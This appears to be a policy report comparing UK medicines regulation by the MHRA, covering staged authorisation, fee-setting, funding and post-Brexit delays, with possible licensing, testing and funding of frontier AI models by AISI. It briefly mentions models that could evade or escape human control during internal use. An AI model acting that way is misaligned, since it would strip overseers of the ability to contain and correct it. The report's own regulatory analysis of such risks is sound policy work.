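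It is difficult to decide which changes are big enough to need a new assessment. In February 2026 the MHRA invited clinicians, companies and regulators to try out a draft flowchart on three real products, one of which used a large language model to summarise patients' notes. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records that participants agreed some changes, such as extending a tool from adults to children, would probably need reassessment. They also thought that a manufacturer should not use a plan for any change whose effects it could not monitor. But they could not settle when a series of small updates, each harmless alone, adds up to a new product, or how to handle changes to an underlying model that may be hard to see from outside. The second problem will be common for devices built on another company's language model.

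By then the MHRA had set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory group formed in September 2025 and led by two NHS doctors. The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the existing rules were sufficient, as reported in HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the figure is a weak guide to wider opinion.

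The commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. It argued that existing approaches suit products that change little and can be judged at a single point in time, whereas AI devices may change quickly and perform differently between hospitals. Its main proposal for new models was staged authorisation, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) likens to L-plates for learner drivers. Healthcare providers would first use a model under close supervision and tight restrictions, and the manufacturer would get a fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe in real use. The commission also wanted monitoring throughout a device's working life, a way for the public to look up each device's safety record, and fines for manufacturers that break the rules.

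Staged authorisation could easily become a way to sell products on little evidence, particularly if hospitals come to depend on a tool before the final decision. Commission members recognised part of this risk when they discussed early access in March. Their *Summary minutes* (2026) record a concern that manufacturers should still have to show that their products are safe and benefit patients. Members also said that hospitals would have to show they had suitable staff, systems and safeguards.

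The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, but on staged authorisation it promised only to explore new pathways. The MHRA was to issue draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026 and consult on their classification in 2027. A full timetable is due by spring 2027, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). Staged authorisation of AI devices is therefore still a proposal, with no results to guide a similar scheme for frontier models.

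### The same steps for a frontier model

Each step in the life of a medicine has a rough equivalent for a frontier model:

| Step for a medicine | Closest equivalent for a frontier model | UK position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial authorisation | Permission to use a powerful new model inside the company | The developer needs no permission |
| Dossier | A written safety case, with test results and a description of safeguards | The developer chooses what to share |
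| Assessment | Officials check the safety case and run their own tests | AISI tests by agreement |
| CHM advice | Advice from a statutory committee of outside specialists | No such committee exists |
| Decision | Permission to release the model | The developer decides |
| Conditions | Limits on who can use the model and what it can control | The developer sets its own |
| Inspection | Visits to check security, containment and internal use | AISI has no power to inspect |
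| Batch testing | A check that the version in use matches the version tested | AISI can check only by agreement |
| Surveillance | Reports of serious incidents and near misses | Developers have no general duty to report to AISI |
| Variation | Review of important updates | The developer needs no approval |
| Suspension and recall | An order to restrict a model or switch it off | No general power exists |

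The most useful thing to copy is the ban on selling unlicensed products, because it keeps a company's product off the market while its application is delayed or questions go unanswered. AI developers can release models without a licence, so delays and unanswered questions hinder the tester instead. A licensing law would make them hold up the model's release.

The MHRA's practice of publishing its assessments would also be worth copying. AISI has no duty to publish its findings. An AI regulator could publish an assessment of every model it licensed, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker. It should also publish when a developer withdraws an application, to avoid repeating the gap in the medicines system.

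The MHRA's reliance on company data would transfer less well to AI. MHRA assessors can mostly review documents because trial methods are well established, inspectors can check the underlying records, and a company can lose its licence for giving false information. AI testing has far fewer settled methods, so for now an AI regulator would need its own staff or an outside laboratory to test models independently of the developer. AISI's staff attack models themselves, which is closer to NIBSC's work on vaccines than to reading a dossier.

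### No agreed measure of success

Efficacy is the hardest part of the medicines system to reproduce. Assessors judge the heart tablet for one stated use, comparing a measured benefit, such as fewer deaths, with measured side effects in the same kind of patient. No endpoint covers everything a frontier model can do, because the same model can write software, answer a question about a rash and help someone break into a hospital's network.

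A regulator could license a model for particular uses, as the MHRA does with medicines. But developers sell general-purpose models because customers can find their own uses for them, and the regulator would struggle to enforce the limits. Doctors can also prescribe medicines for unlicensed uses, but they are trained and take responsibility for that choice. Safety also depends on the setting. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from Cambridge University's AI programme, ai@cam, argues that hospitals must ask whether the model is safe and whether particular people are using a system safely for a particular purpose. Nobody can answer the second question in advance for every user of a general-purpose model.

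Leaving efficacy out would be more practical, because customers can judge for themselves whether a model is useful. The regulator would look only for specified dangers, such as substantial help with cyber attacks or an ability to escape human control, and would refuse a licence to models above some threshold. Parliament or ministers would have to choose that threshold, and nobody has yet done so.

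The tests would also have to be good enough to justify granting or refusing a licence. A successful trial gives positive evidence that a medicine works. But when a model fails a hacking test, it may be incapable of the attack, or the test may have used too few resources to draw the ability out, as AISI warned in July. A licence based on such a result would need to state how hard the testers had tried.

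### Five months or a few weeks

The MHRA typically spends 162 days, or more than five months, on a new substance, excluding time when the clock is stopped. AISI has no guaranteed testing period, and the little public evidence suggests that its testing periods are short. AISI and its American counterpart called their late-2024 tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 preliminary, partly because they had limited time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers from months to days. Those examples are old, and AISI may get longer now, but even four weeks would be about a sixth of the MHRA's median.

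Giving AISI five months for an assessment, as long as the MHRA takes, would create a different problem. In AISI's cyber tests, two recent open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones. If that gap holds, anyone could be able to download a model with similar hacking ability by the time the regulator finished its assessment. Holding back the closed model would then have protected the public from the cyber risk for only a few months, though that may be worthwhile if defenders use the time to repair their systems.

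Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, told a parliamentary inquiry in June that his agency's system assumes a long development time, whereas AI has a much faster cycle, HTN reports. Companies spend years on trials before the 210-day clock starts. An AI regulator would have to do more of its work while the developer was still building the model.

Under the MHRA's rolling review, a company submits parts of the dossier as it finishes them and gets advice along the way. The final phase lasts 100 days, in stages of 60 and 40 with a pause for questions between them, according to the MHRA's *Rolling review for marketing authorisation applications*. That is still slow for AI, but the same principle would help if developers gave AISI early versions during training. The tests just before release would then only have to confirm or correct earlier findings.

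Britain could also save time by accepting American test results for some risks and concentrating its own testing on the risks they don't cover, much as the MHRA uses other regulators' assessments. This would need a partner willing to share its results, and September's dispute with the White House over access suggests that Britain cannot count on one.

Batch testing comes closest to the speed that AI developers expect. NIBSC can work quickly because the licence already defines what an acceptable vaccine looks like, and each batch should match the last. An AI regulator could use the same approach to check small updates against an approved version, but not to check a new generation of models, which developers build to do things that the previous generation could not.

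### Use before release

Medicines law requires authorisation for clinical trials, before a product goes on sale, because people can be harmed during development. An AI licence that applied only at public release would miss the same kind of risk. Developers first use new models inside their own companies, including to help build the next ones, and a model capable of evading control could do so at that stage.

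Parliament could copy trial authorisation by requiring permission before a company lets a powerful model act on the company's systems or on the internet. The threshold would be hard to define, because a model gains abilities gradually during training and its developer may put it to work in small steps, whereas everyone can identify the first dose of a medicine that a person takes.

Location is a bigger obstacle, because the MHRA authorises trials only in the UK and most frontier developers build their models elsewhere. But the MHRA also inspects foreign factories that supply the British market, and a manufacturer that refuses an inspection can lose access to that market. An AI law could use the same leverage by requiring developers to include records of containment and internal use in their applications and to let inspectors check them. This would give companies a reason to be careful abroad,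 but only if they valued the British market enough to comply, which Reynolds doubts. The records would also reach British officials only after the riskiest internal use had taken place.

### Updates and open weights

Developers change a model after release far more often than drug companies change a tablet. They may adjust the model itself, its standing instructions, the filters that block dangerous requests, or the tools it can use. If each important change had to wait 56 days, as a major change to a medicine typically does, the regulator could delay repairs to a faulty safeguard.

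A change control plan suits this better. The developer might be free to correct errors and strengthen safeguards, but would need a new assessment before weakening safeguards or giving the model new ways to act without supervision. Participants in February's workshop struggled to draw such lines even for products that each do one fairly narrow job. Drawing them for a general-purpose model is harder, because an update meant to make it better at programming may also make it better at hacking. The regulator could not rely on the developer's description of a change. It would need tests of the updated model, at least for updates above a certain size.

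Staged authorisation would work reasonably well for models that run on the developer's own computers. The regulator could first allow access to a limited group, and then widen or withdraw it depending on what problems appeared. Someone would have to watch for those problems. In a hospital, trained staff can compare an AI tool's output with their own judgement. But the early users of a general-purpose model may include software firms, banks and schools, and no profession is responsible for supervising all of them.

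A developer could switch off a hosted model much faster than a drug company could collect tablets from pharmacies, so the power to suspend a product would be stronger for hosted models than for medicines.

Withdrawal would be close to useless for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies and users can strip out the safeguards. The supervised first stage would also be impossible, because it depends on somebody controlling access. The regulator would have to make any meaningful decision before the weights are public. The law could require stronger evidence for an open release, or require a developer to offer the model as a hosted service for some months before publishing the weights. The second option would delay the benefits of open models, which let researchers and small companies work without a large developer's permission, but it would give the regulator evidence from real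 use while recall was still possible.

Neither rule would stop a developer overseas from publishing weights without asking Britain. The MHRA has a similar problem with illegal medicines. Al-Faruque reports that it removed a record 28.5 million doses from circulation in 2025–26. But criminals have to manufacture, store and ship those doses, which gives officers a chance to seize them. People in Britain can copy a model at home without any physical goods crossing the border for officers to search.

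## How the MHRA is funded by fees

A company that wants to license a new medicine pays the MHRA £124,194 for the assessment, whether the MHRA approves or refuses the licence. Once the medicine is on sale, the company pays an annual fee for holding the licence and further fees for inspections and changes. The health department pays for buildings and equipment, some of the laboratory science and much of the work on medical devices.

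### The trading fund, 2003 to 2022

For its first 19 years the MHRA was a trading fund, a government body that pays its costs from its own receipts. The Government Trading Funds Act 1973 lets ministers set one up, with the Treasury's agreement, for work that mostly pays for itself. The MHRA could keep a surplus to spend in a later year, and it could borrow. It therefore depended less on the money Parliament votes each year than an ordinary part of a department did.

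Ministers revoked the trading fund on 1 April 2022. The MHRA kept its fees, but its income and spending now count towards the health department's budget. That budget has separate annual limits for running costs and for capital (buildings, equipment and large computer systems). According to its 2024–25 annual report, the MHRA can use only capital provided by the health department or another part of government (MHRA, 2025). Fees can therefore pay the scientists who test vaccines, but a major repair to their laboratory needs government money.

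Annual limits also put pressure on the agency to spend its money before the year ends. In July 2026 its finance team forecast that £2.3m of the year's capital would go unspent and urged projects to carry out their spending plans quickly, according to the papers for the MHRA's *Board Meeting Held in Public* (2026). A trading fund could have kept the money for the following year.

### Where the money comes from

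In 2024–25 the MHRA earned £158.5m in trading income, its term for fees, sales and research grants:

| Source | £ million |
|---|---|
| Annual fees for holding medicine licences | 46.8 |
| Licence applications, renewals and changes | 43.1 |
| Research grants, biological standards and batch testing | 24.9 |
| Access to anonymised patient records for research | 17.9 |
| Inspections | 7.6 |
| British Pharmacopoeia (published quality standards) | 6.4 |
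| Clinical trials | 4.1 |
| Medical devices | 4.0 |
| Tobacco and e-cigarette products | 2.3 |
| Other | 1.5 |

Makers of licensed medicines pay annual fees, which bring in slightly more than application fees do. The annual fees vary with the type of medicine, how long it has been on sale and the value of its sales. They pay for work that the MHRA cannot charge to a particular applicant, such as monitoring side effects and pursuing criminals, including by raiding illegal factories that produce weight-loss injections.

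In the fees consultation it opened in August, the MHRA (2026) says that around 80% of its income comes from statutory fees. The share appears lower in the 2024–25 figures. Annual fees, licensing, inspections, trials, devices and tobacco products are the clearly statutory items, and they add up to about £108m, or 68% of trading income. Batch-testing fees would raise that somewhat, but the accounts combine them with research. Fees also went up in 2025, so the share has probably grown.

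The 68% figure excludes the health department's contribution, which was £64.0m in 2024–25, and the 80% figure probably does too. If that contribution is added to trading income, the £108m is just under half of everything the MHRA received.

The department's £64.0m included £30.5m of capital funding. Another £12.5m went on scientific work and £8.1m on regulating devices, because the MHRA lacks the legal power to charge for some of its work in both areas. The remaining £12.9m was one-off grants, including £1m for the AI Airlock, a programme in which manufacturers try out AI medical devices under the MHRA's supervision.

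Before this funding, the MHRA spent £43.3m more than it earned, in line with its agreement with the department. The MHRA's summary of its 2025–26 results reports a "healthy surplus" but doesn't give the amount. That almost certainly means a surplus after the department's contribution, because the 2026–27 budget still has a large gap between income and costs. The July board papers show £197.7m of income and £234.0m of running costs, with the department covering £33.1m of the difference. The papers label the remaining £3m or so "running hot", which usually means planning to spend slightly more than the money available because some projects will run late.

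### How the MHRA sets a fee

Under the Treasury's cost-recovery rule, a public charge should normally cover the full cost of the service and no more. To apply it, the MHRA lists the tasks involved in a service, estimates how long they take and which grades of staff do them, and adds a share of the cost of management and computer systems. In simplified form:

> fee = (staff time × cost of that time) + share of overheads

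A company therefore pays the same application fee to have a new medicine assessed whether the medicine becomes a bestseller or barely sells, and only the annual fee depends on sales.

Ministers set the fees in regulations under the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021. They must consult first, and their overriding objective must be to safeguard public health. They must also consider the safety and availability of medicines, and whether companies will see the UK as a good place to develop, test and supply them. These duties leave ministers some room to judge who should pay, as the subsidy for device surveillance shows.

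The company with the heart failure tablet is a useful example. Its assessment costs £124,194 under the fees for 2025 to 2027. From April 2027 the MHRA proposes to charge £157,366, an increase of £33,172 in two parts:

1. **Indexation adds £11,091.** This is an 8.93% increase to keep up with the cost of staff. It combines a 1.76% increase for employers' National Insurance, 0.9% because the 2026–27 civil service pay award was higher than the MHRA had assumed, and assumed pay awards of 3% in each of the next two years.
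2. **A targeted increase adds £22,081.** This would pay for more assessors, training and better computer systems, so that the MHRA can deliver decisions more reliably.

The indexation figure is questionable because all of its components are staff costs, which make up only about 60% of the MHRA's budgeted spending in 2026–27. Applying it to the whole fee assumes that the agency's other costs will rise as fast as pay.

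The tablet's maker would pay other fees before and after the licence:

| Service | Fee now | Proposed from April 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific advice on a highly complex question | £17,516 | £22,555 |
| Application to run a clinical trial (higher rate) | £4,656 | £5,900 |
| Licence assessment for a new substance | £124,194 | £157,366 |
| Inspection of manufacturing or trials | £5,251 | £6,110 |
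| Annual fee for a new substance | £11,627 | £12,665 |
| Assessment of a standard major change | £1,593 | £2,018 |
| Major safety review (one or two active ingredients) | £61,408 | £66,892 |

Unlike the rest, the safety review normally starts with a concern about a medicine rather than a request from the company. The MHRA can therefore charge for some work that nobody applied for, provided Parliament has authorised the fee and there is a company to bill.

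### The August 2026 proposals

The consultation ran from 17 August to 25 September. The MHRA proposed raising 180 fees (62% of the total) by 8.93%. Another 25, mostly for services where companies particularly value speed, would rise by about 27% including indexation.

A further 73 fees would change because they no longer match the MHRA's costs. For example, the fee for a meeting to get regulatory advice on a device would rise from £987 to £2,245, and the fee for one kind of application that relies on a foreign regulator's assessment would rise from £23,205 to £44,486. Where the old fee was below cost, taxpayers or other companies had been making up the difference.

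Up to 10 companies a year could pay an extra £100,000 for a priority slot, which would cut the MHRA's timetable for a new substance from 210 days to 180. The heart tablet's assessment would then cost £257,366. But the MHRA's median time was already 162 days this spring. Unless the MHRA counts the 180 days differently, perhaps by including the time a company spends answering questions, companies would be paying more for certainty than for speed. They may still want a slot, because in the MHRA's research they put a high value on predictable decisions, and smaller ones worried about their "burn rate", or how fast they spend money before a product earns any. The fee looks more like a price than a calculation of costs, since a priority assessment is unlikely to cost the MHRA exactly £100,000 more than a normal one.

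The MHRA would also guarantee some deadlines: 90 days for a first assessment of a new substance, 14 days for an initial assessment of a first-in-human trial, and 45 working days for the faster scientific advice that companies can pay for. If it missed a deadline, it would refund the part of the targeted increase that relates to performance, but the company would still pay the original fee and indexation.

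For the heart tablet, the rebate could not exceed £22,081, or 14% of the fee. That is small compared with the cost of a delayed launch, and the MHRA found that companies care more about punctual decisions than compensation. The rebate could also prolong delays, because a regulator that misses deadlines for lack of assessors would have to return some of the money it needs to hire more.

The MHRA proposes vouchers that would cover the whole fee for small and medium-sized firms with substantial operations in the UK, up to a total of £2m a year. At the proposed rate, £2m would pay for 12 assessments of new substances and nothing else. Under cost recovery, the MHRA cannot simply add the cost of the vouchers to larger companies' bills. It expects to pay for them with savings from more efficient working.

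The annual fee for monitoring devices after they go on sale is the clearest exception to full cost recovery. The MHRA introduced it in April 2026 at £300 for each broad category of device a manufacturer sells, with the government paying part of the cost. The original plan was to charge the full cost from 2027–28. The MHRA now proposes a 70% increase to £511, with £8.45m of continued government subsidy for 2027–28 and 2028–29 to soften the effect on smaller manufacturers.

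All of these changes need new regulations before they can take effect on 1 April 2027.

### What testing an AI model might cost

An AI regulator that followed the cost-recovery rule would start with a simple sum:

> assessment fee = annual cost of chargeable testing ÷ number of assessments

Nobody has published how much of AISI's £66m annual budget goes on testing particular models, as opposed to research and advice to government, so the following example rests on assumptions:

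- Half the budget, £33m, pays for tests that the regulator could charge to a developer.
- The regulator carries out 15 assessments a year. AISI had tested more than 30 models by July 2026, or about 11 a year since its launch, and a licensing law would probably add some important updates.
- The two largest developers submit four models each and the third-largest submits three. Two smaller developers submit two each.
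- Every assessment costs the same.

The fee would be £2.2m (£33m ÷ 15), about 14 times what the MHRA proposes to charge for assessing a new medicine. It would be higher partly because AISI's staff run their own tests.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Chargeable cost | 10 assessments | 15 assessments | 30 assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| £33m (half the budget) | £3.3m | £2.2m | £1.1m |
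| £66m (the whole budget) | £6.6m | £4.4m | £2.2m |

The columns also show how a change in the number of releases affects the regulator's income from one year to the next. If it sets a fee of £2.2m and developers submit 10 models instead of 15, its income falls from £33m to £22m, but it still has to pay the specialists it has hired. It cannot easily let them go and recruit them again when the next models arrive.

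A large developer could afford £2.2m, which is small compared with the cost of building a frontier model. A start-up or university group whose model crossed the threshold would find it much harder to pay. The regulator would need something like the MHRA's vouchers, but a single free assessment would cost more than the £2m the MHRA plans to spend on its vouchers each year.

### What happens if a developer leaves

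In this example the two largest developers pay £17.6m between them, or 53% of the regulator's fee income. The largest three pay £24.2m, or 73%.

If one of the two largest developers stopped offering its models in Britain, the regulator would lose £8.8m, more than a quarter of its fees. It would have fewer models to test, so some of its costs would fall. If they fell by half of the lost income, it would need to recover £28.6m from the remaining 11 assessments, and the fee per assessment would rise to £2.6m. If they did not fall at all, the fee would be £3m. If the other large developer also left and costs still did not fall, the departures alone would raise the fee for the three remaining companies to more than £4.7m.

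The fee alone would be unlikely to drive a large developer away, but a refused licence or a dispute between governments might. During September's dispute with the White House, AISI lost access but kept its income because taxpayers fund it. If it had depended on assessment fees, it would have lost most of its income too, which would have given the American government a second way to put pressure on a British regulator. A longer dispute could have left AISI unable to pay its staff.

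The MHRA is much less exposed to any one company. It approves hundreds of medicines a year, assessed 5,116 clinical trial applications in 2025–26, and collects annual fees on medicines approved in earlier years. The £124,194 fee for one new substance is less than 0.1% of its 2024–25 trading income. Losing one customer would cut our imaginary AI regulator's income by the same proportion as losing all £43.1m of licensing income would have cut the MHRA's. The MHRA also charges device manufacturers annual fees, budgeted at £8.8m for 2026–27, which at £300 each implies about 29,000 separate charges.

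The MHRA lost income despite its wide customer base when Brexit ended its paid work for the European medicines regulator. An AI regulator with five customers would face a similar loss whenever one of them left.

A trading fund would help, because the regulator could build up a reserve in good years and spend it while adjusting to the loss of a customer. An executive agency without a trading fund would have to ask its department for money mid-year. But the reserve would be hard to build under strict cost recovery, because the regulator could not charge more than its costs, so ministers would probably have to provide the initial sum.

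### Paying for each assessment

Charging a fee for each assessment makes developers pay for the work they cause, so taxpayers do not subsidise some of the world's richest companies. If poorly prepared applications cost more, developers also have a reason to submit good evidence.

Charging for each assessment also gives developers a reason to avoid them. They might release fewer, larger updates, or describe a substantial update as a minor one. The MHRA limits this problem by charging much less for changes than for new products. Its proposed fee for a standard major change is about 1.3% of the fee for a new substance. At the same proportion, the fee for an AI update would be about £28,000, enough to pay for a brief check but not for repeating all the tests.

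The regulator could not make a profit under the cost-recovery rule, but it would still have an incentive to carry out more assessments, because they would support a larger organisation. Developers might reasonably suspect it of demanding reassessments to protect jobs. It might also go easy on a large customer whose fees it needed.

Compulsory fees would need an Act, because the government cannot impose a charge without Parliament's authority. The Act could follow the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021, which lets ministers charge fees and set the amounts in regulations after consulting. AISI could probably charge for voluntary tests by agreement without a new law, as the MHRA does when it sells biological standards. But developers are unlikely to pay millions of pounds for a test they do not have to take, so AISI could lose the access it already has if it charged.

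Fees for individual assessments would also leave important work unfunded. No developer would apply for a study of whether cheap tests underestimate a model's hacking ability, and the maker of an open-weight model published overseas might not apply to a British regulator at all. If AISI tested five such open-weight models a year at £2.2m each, it would need another £11m a year, and the cost-recovery rule would prevent it from adding that to the fees of developers who did apply.

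### An annual levy

Developers would pay an annual levy for being in the market, however many models they released. The MHRA's annual licence fees work similarly and are its largest source of trading income, because so much of its work continues after approval. For AI, a levy could pay for investigating incidents, monitoring models in use and keeping a permanent team of testers. Developers would pay nothing extra to submit another model, so they would have less reason to hide an update.

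Parliament would have to decide who pays the levy. It could base the levy on revenue, as it did in the Online Safety Act 2023. Under that Act, services with qualifying worldwide revenue of at least £250m pay Ofcom's online safety costs, unless they earn less than £10m in the UK. This can reach foreign companies and spares small ones. But a developer that gives its model away may have little or no revenue, even if the model is dangerous. A levy on the computing power used for training would catch more of these developers, though regulators would find computing power harder to check than revenue.

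A levy needs clearer authority from Parliament than a fee, because it makes companies pay for work they did not request and may not benefit from. Parliament would have to specify in the Act how the regulator could spend the money, or developers could challenge it for funding general research. The US government could also object to a levy that fell almost entirely on American companies, as it has already threatened tariffs over Britain's digital services tax.

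It would make the regulator's income steadier, but if a developer left Britain and stopped paying, the others would have to pay more or the regulator would have to cut its work.

### General taxation

Taxpayers now fund AISI with £66m a year, about £1 for each person in the UK, which the country can easily afford. Taxation can pay for research that no company wants, tests of models whose makers will never apply, and work on risks that have yet to appear in any product. The testers also keep their budget if a developer leaves. Tax funding needs no new charging power, because Parliament already votes money for departments each year.

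Because AISI's testing is free, developers have little reason to limit how much of its time they take up, and they may come to treat it as an extra testing team paid for by the public. AISI also depends on ministers for its money. A government that wanted faster growth from AI could cut the testers' budget without changing the law, and might find that easier than overruling them in public. The MHRA's fees give it some protection from such cuts, although its income now counts within the health department's budget and ministers still approve the fees.

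A separate tax on AI companies would raise the money from the industry, but it would need legislation, normally a Finance Act. The receipts would usually go to the Treasury along with other taxes, and future governments could spend them on things other than testing.

### A mixture for AI

The MHRA's application fees pay for its decisions, its annual fees pay for surveillance and enforcement, and taxpayers fund much of the rest of its work. A similar division would suit AI testing better than relying on assessment fees.

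In the example, taxpayers could continue to provide £33m for research, standards and tests of models that nobody submits. An annual levy could raise £16.5m to keep the testing team and its equipment in place. Assessment fees would then cover only the other £16.5m, which is the total additional cost of testing the submitted models, and each fee would fall from £2.2m to £1.1m.

If one of the two largest developers then left, the regulator would lose £4.4m in fees but save about the same by testing four fewer models. It would also lose that company's share of the levy. The Act could require the department to cover this loss for a year or two, or let the agency hold a reserve like the one the MHRA could keep before 2022. Without either, the regulator would have to cut its testing team or charge the remaining developers more when they might also be thinking of leaving.

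## Staff losses and late decisions from 2021

The MHRA met its 30-day limit for every clinical trial application in 2020–21, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2020/21* (2021). European Pharmaceutical Review's *MHRA releases its CTA application performance metrics* reports that by July 2023 companies were waiting an average of about 119 days for a decision on trials in patients. Licensing also fell behind and took longer to recover. Companies paid most of the agency's costs throughout, so the delays are a useful test of whether industry fees protect a regulator from financial strain.

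### The loss of European income

Before Brexit, the MHRA earned fees for assessing medicines on behalf of the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates them for the whole EU. The best public estimate of the lost income is second-hand. PoliticsHome's *Brexit Has Left A £30m Funding Black Hole At Medicines Regulator* reports that a senior MHRA official told people in the industry that regulatory changes after Brexit could cost the agency £20m to £30m. The MHRA did not dispute the estimate, which may cover more than European fees.

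The accounts are roughly consistent with the lower end. Fee income was £124.0m in 2018–19, when preparations for Brexit had already reduced it, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*. By 2020–21 income from customers was £103.2m. But the MHRA attributed the last year's fall mainly to lower annual fees and to laboratory sales that it had postponed while working on Covid-19. The health department partly offset the loss with £12.8m of EU exit funding that year, then phased it out.

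Trading income rose the following year, which is harder to reconcile with a simple account of lost income. *The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency annual report and accounts 2021/22* (2022) puts it at £150.3m, up £3.8m, partly because more products needed UK licences. That increase seems correct only if both years' totals include the department's money. Excluding that money, customers paid about £120m, some £17m more than the year before.

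The MHRA ended 2021–22 with an operating deficit of £11.4m, which it attributed mainly to the £11.8m it spent that year on reorganising itself, including £4.2m on redundancies. It paid for the reorganisation from reserves that it would no longer be free to spend once its trading fund closed in April 2022.

### The reorganisation

Leaked documents seen by the BMJ in July 2021 forecast that the MHRA's income could fall by 15–20% while its operating costs rose by £7m to £9m a year, according to Pink Sheet's *UK Regulator To Lose 20% Of Staff In Post-Brexit Cost-Cutting Plans*. The agency proposed to cut about 300 roles, a fifth of its workforce. It cited Brexit, financial pressure, the government's life sciences strategy and the Cumberlege review's call for it to focus on patients.

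Three unions told the health secretary in a letter that the real problem was ministers' failure to replace the lost funding. They argued that workloads had risen and that cuts on this scale could cause an "exodus of talented staff" (Civil Service World, *Medicines regulator MHRA to cut hundreds of jobs*). Derek Hill, a specialist in device regulation at University College London, said in Chemistry World's *MHRA to cut 300 jobs amid financial pressures arising from Brexit* that ministers should be increasing the agency's budget.

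The reduction seems to have been smaller than planned, at least at first. Average staff numbers fell by 7.8%, or roughly 108 people, in 2021–22. But an annual average understates cuts made late in the year, and the MHRA only began filling its new structure in January 2022.

The total also doesn't show who left. Pink Sheet reported that the agency offered voluntary exit to staff in licensing, inspection, devices and safety monitoring. Those with the best prospects elsewhere had the most reason to accept. The leadership changed too, and five of the seven executive directors on the board in March 2022 had joined the board since July 2021.

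The agency later grew again, to the equivalent of 1,603 full-time staff at the end of May 2026, according to the MHRA's *Public Pack* (2026) for July's board meeting. It had averaged 1,388 people in 2020–21, before the cuts.

### How far decisions slipped

The MHRA's performance slipped first in licensing. In 2021–22 it assessed 92% of new substances within its 80-day target for that stage, down from 100%. It completed only 54% of assessments on time under one of the European procedures it still took part in, compared with at least 96% the year before. The agency expected its new structure to fix these delays by September 2022.

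The MHRA's handling of clinical trial applications still looked good that year, with 99.6% assessed within 30 days. But that figure left out applications made through a pilot in which the MHRA and an ethics committee reviewed the trial together.

By spring 2023 the agency was calling the trial backlog its "highest priority" (*FOI 23/343*). The March 2023 Budget gave it an extra £10m over two years to speed up access to new treatments, less than it had received for EU exit in 2020–21 alone. In May Lord O'Shaughnessy, a former health minister, published a review of commercial clinical trials for the government. He recommended that companies get all the main approvals for a trial, including ethics approval, within 60 days.

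The MHRA caught up abruptly, assessing 320 trial applications in August 2023, compared with 38 in July. The full backlog had been 966, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmacy professionals will be vital to the MHRA’s regulatory work in 2025*, and trial decisions have been within target since September 2023.

That August, the MHRA also began matching the depth of its review to each trial's risk. The MHRA and the University of Liverpool later studied the first year of this approach and found that the agency had assessed 99% of initial applications within 30 days, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Time to approve UK clinical trials has more than halved, says MHRA*. The new method started in the same month as the catch-up, so their effects are hard to separate.

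Licensing took about 18 months longer to recover. In December 2023, decisions on established medicines, which include generic copies of older drugs, took 333 days on average, against a legal timetable of 210 (The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA eliminates backlog of medicines awaiting marketing authorisation*). Generics manufacturers complained that some licences were taking two years or more. The MHRA counted 1,167 applications in its original backlog and worked through them in date order, but gave priority to medicines that could prevent a shortage and to first generic versions. Applications have been on time since 1 September 2024, and the agency had cleared the backlog by March 2025.

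In September 2026 the MHRA decided 97% of applications for trials and device investigations, and all national licence applications, on time. But the median for established medicines was 200 days, only 10 days under the 210-day limit, and the number of applications is still rising. In May the agency had 161 vacancies, about 10% of its posts.

### What caused the delays

A staff shortage is the explanation with the most direct evidence, because the MHRA itself blamed "resource constraints" for most of the licensing targets it missed in 2021–22. New duties made the shortage worse. The agency had to convert EU-wide licences into British ones, and when technical problems delayed that work in early 2021, managers moved experienced staff onto it from new applications. One assessment was also late because the agency put Covid-19 antivirals ahead of it.

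Old computer systems and weak management probably contributed. The MHRA traced many of its problems to systems left over from earlier mergers, which it had never properly joined up. Government auditors rated its preparations for losing the trading fund "unsatisfactory", partly because finance staff had drawn up the plans with little direction from senior leaders. Systems remain a weakness, and a fault disrupted the online service for trial applications this summer.

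Lost income better explains why managers wanted a smaller agency than why decisions were late. Customers were paying more by 2021–22, but the MHRA was losing assessors as the work arrived. The published evidence does not show how much each cause contributed to the delays.

Some medicines also reached Britain late because their makers applied late. The UK approved 35 novel medicines in 2021 and the EU approved 40. Imperial College London reported that two manufacturers said they had waited for European approval before applying in Britain. An AI regulator could face the same problem if developers dealt with larger markets first.

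### Civil service rules apply even when companies pay

Because the MHRA's staff are civil servants, the Cabinet Office's annual guidance limits how much the agency can raise their pay, and the agency needs a special case to exceed that limit. In 2021 unions complained that fewer MHRA staff would have to do more work during a pay freeze, according to Pharmafile. Higher fees alone would not have let the agency pay those staff more.

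The rules can also push costs up. The guidance for 2026–27 appeared in May, after the financial year had begun, and allowed a larger rise than the MHRA had budgeted for. The agency cannot pass on the extra cost until new fee regulations take effect, in April 2027 at the earliest.

Other controls limit how quickly an agency can change its workforce. In November 2021 the Cabinet Office tightened its rules on temporary workers, and the MHRA cut its spending on them in a year when it was missing targets because it had too few staff. The agency also needed Cabinet Office approval for its redundancy schemes, and it broke the rules by failing to get Treasury approval for one severance payment. Permanent recruitment normally requires open competition, and the Civil Service Commission oversees the exceptions.

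### Pay and recruitment for AI testers

AISI already pays more than normal civil service rates. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, split between a base salary and a "technical allowance". At the top of the range, the allowance was larger than the base salary. The employer's pension contribution of about 29% applied only to the base salary. Leading AI companies can still pay several times as much, so the institute depends on people who value public service or early access to unreleased models.

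Becoming an executive agency would neither protect nor abolish the allowance. AISI's staff would still be civil servants, and the new agency would need authority to keep paying them above the normal scales. Ministers could grant this authority when they set up the agency, but a later government could withdraw it. A regulator outside the civil service would have more freedom. The Financial Conduct Authority, for example, raises levies from financial firms and sets its own pay.

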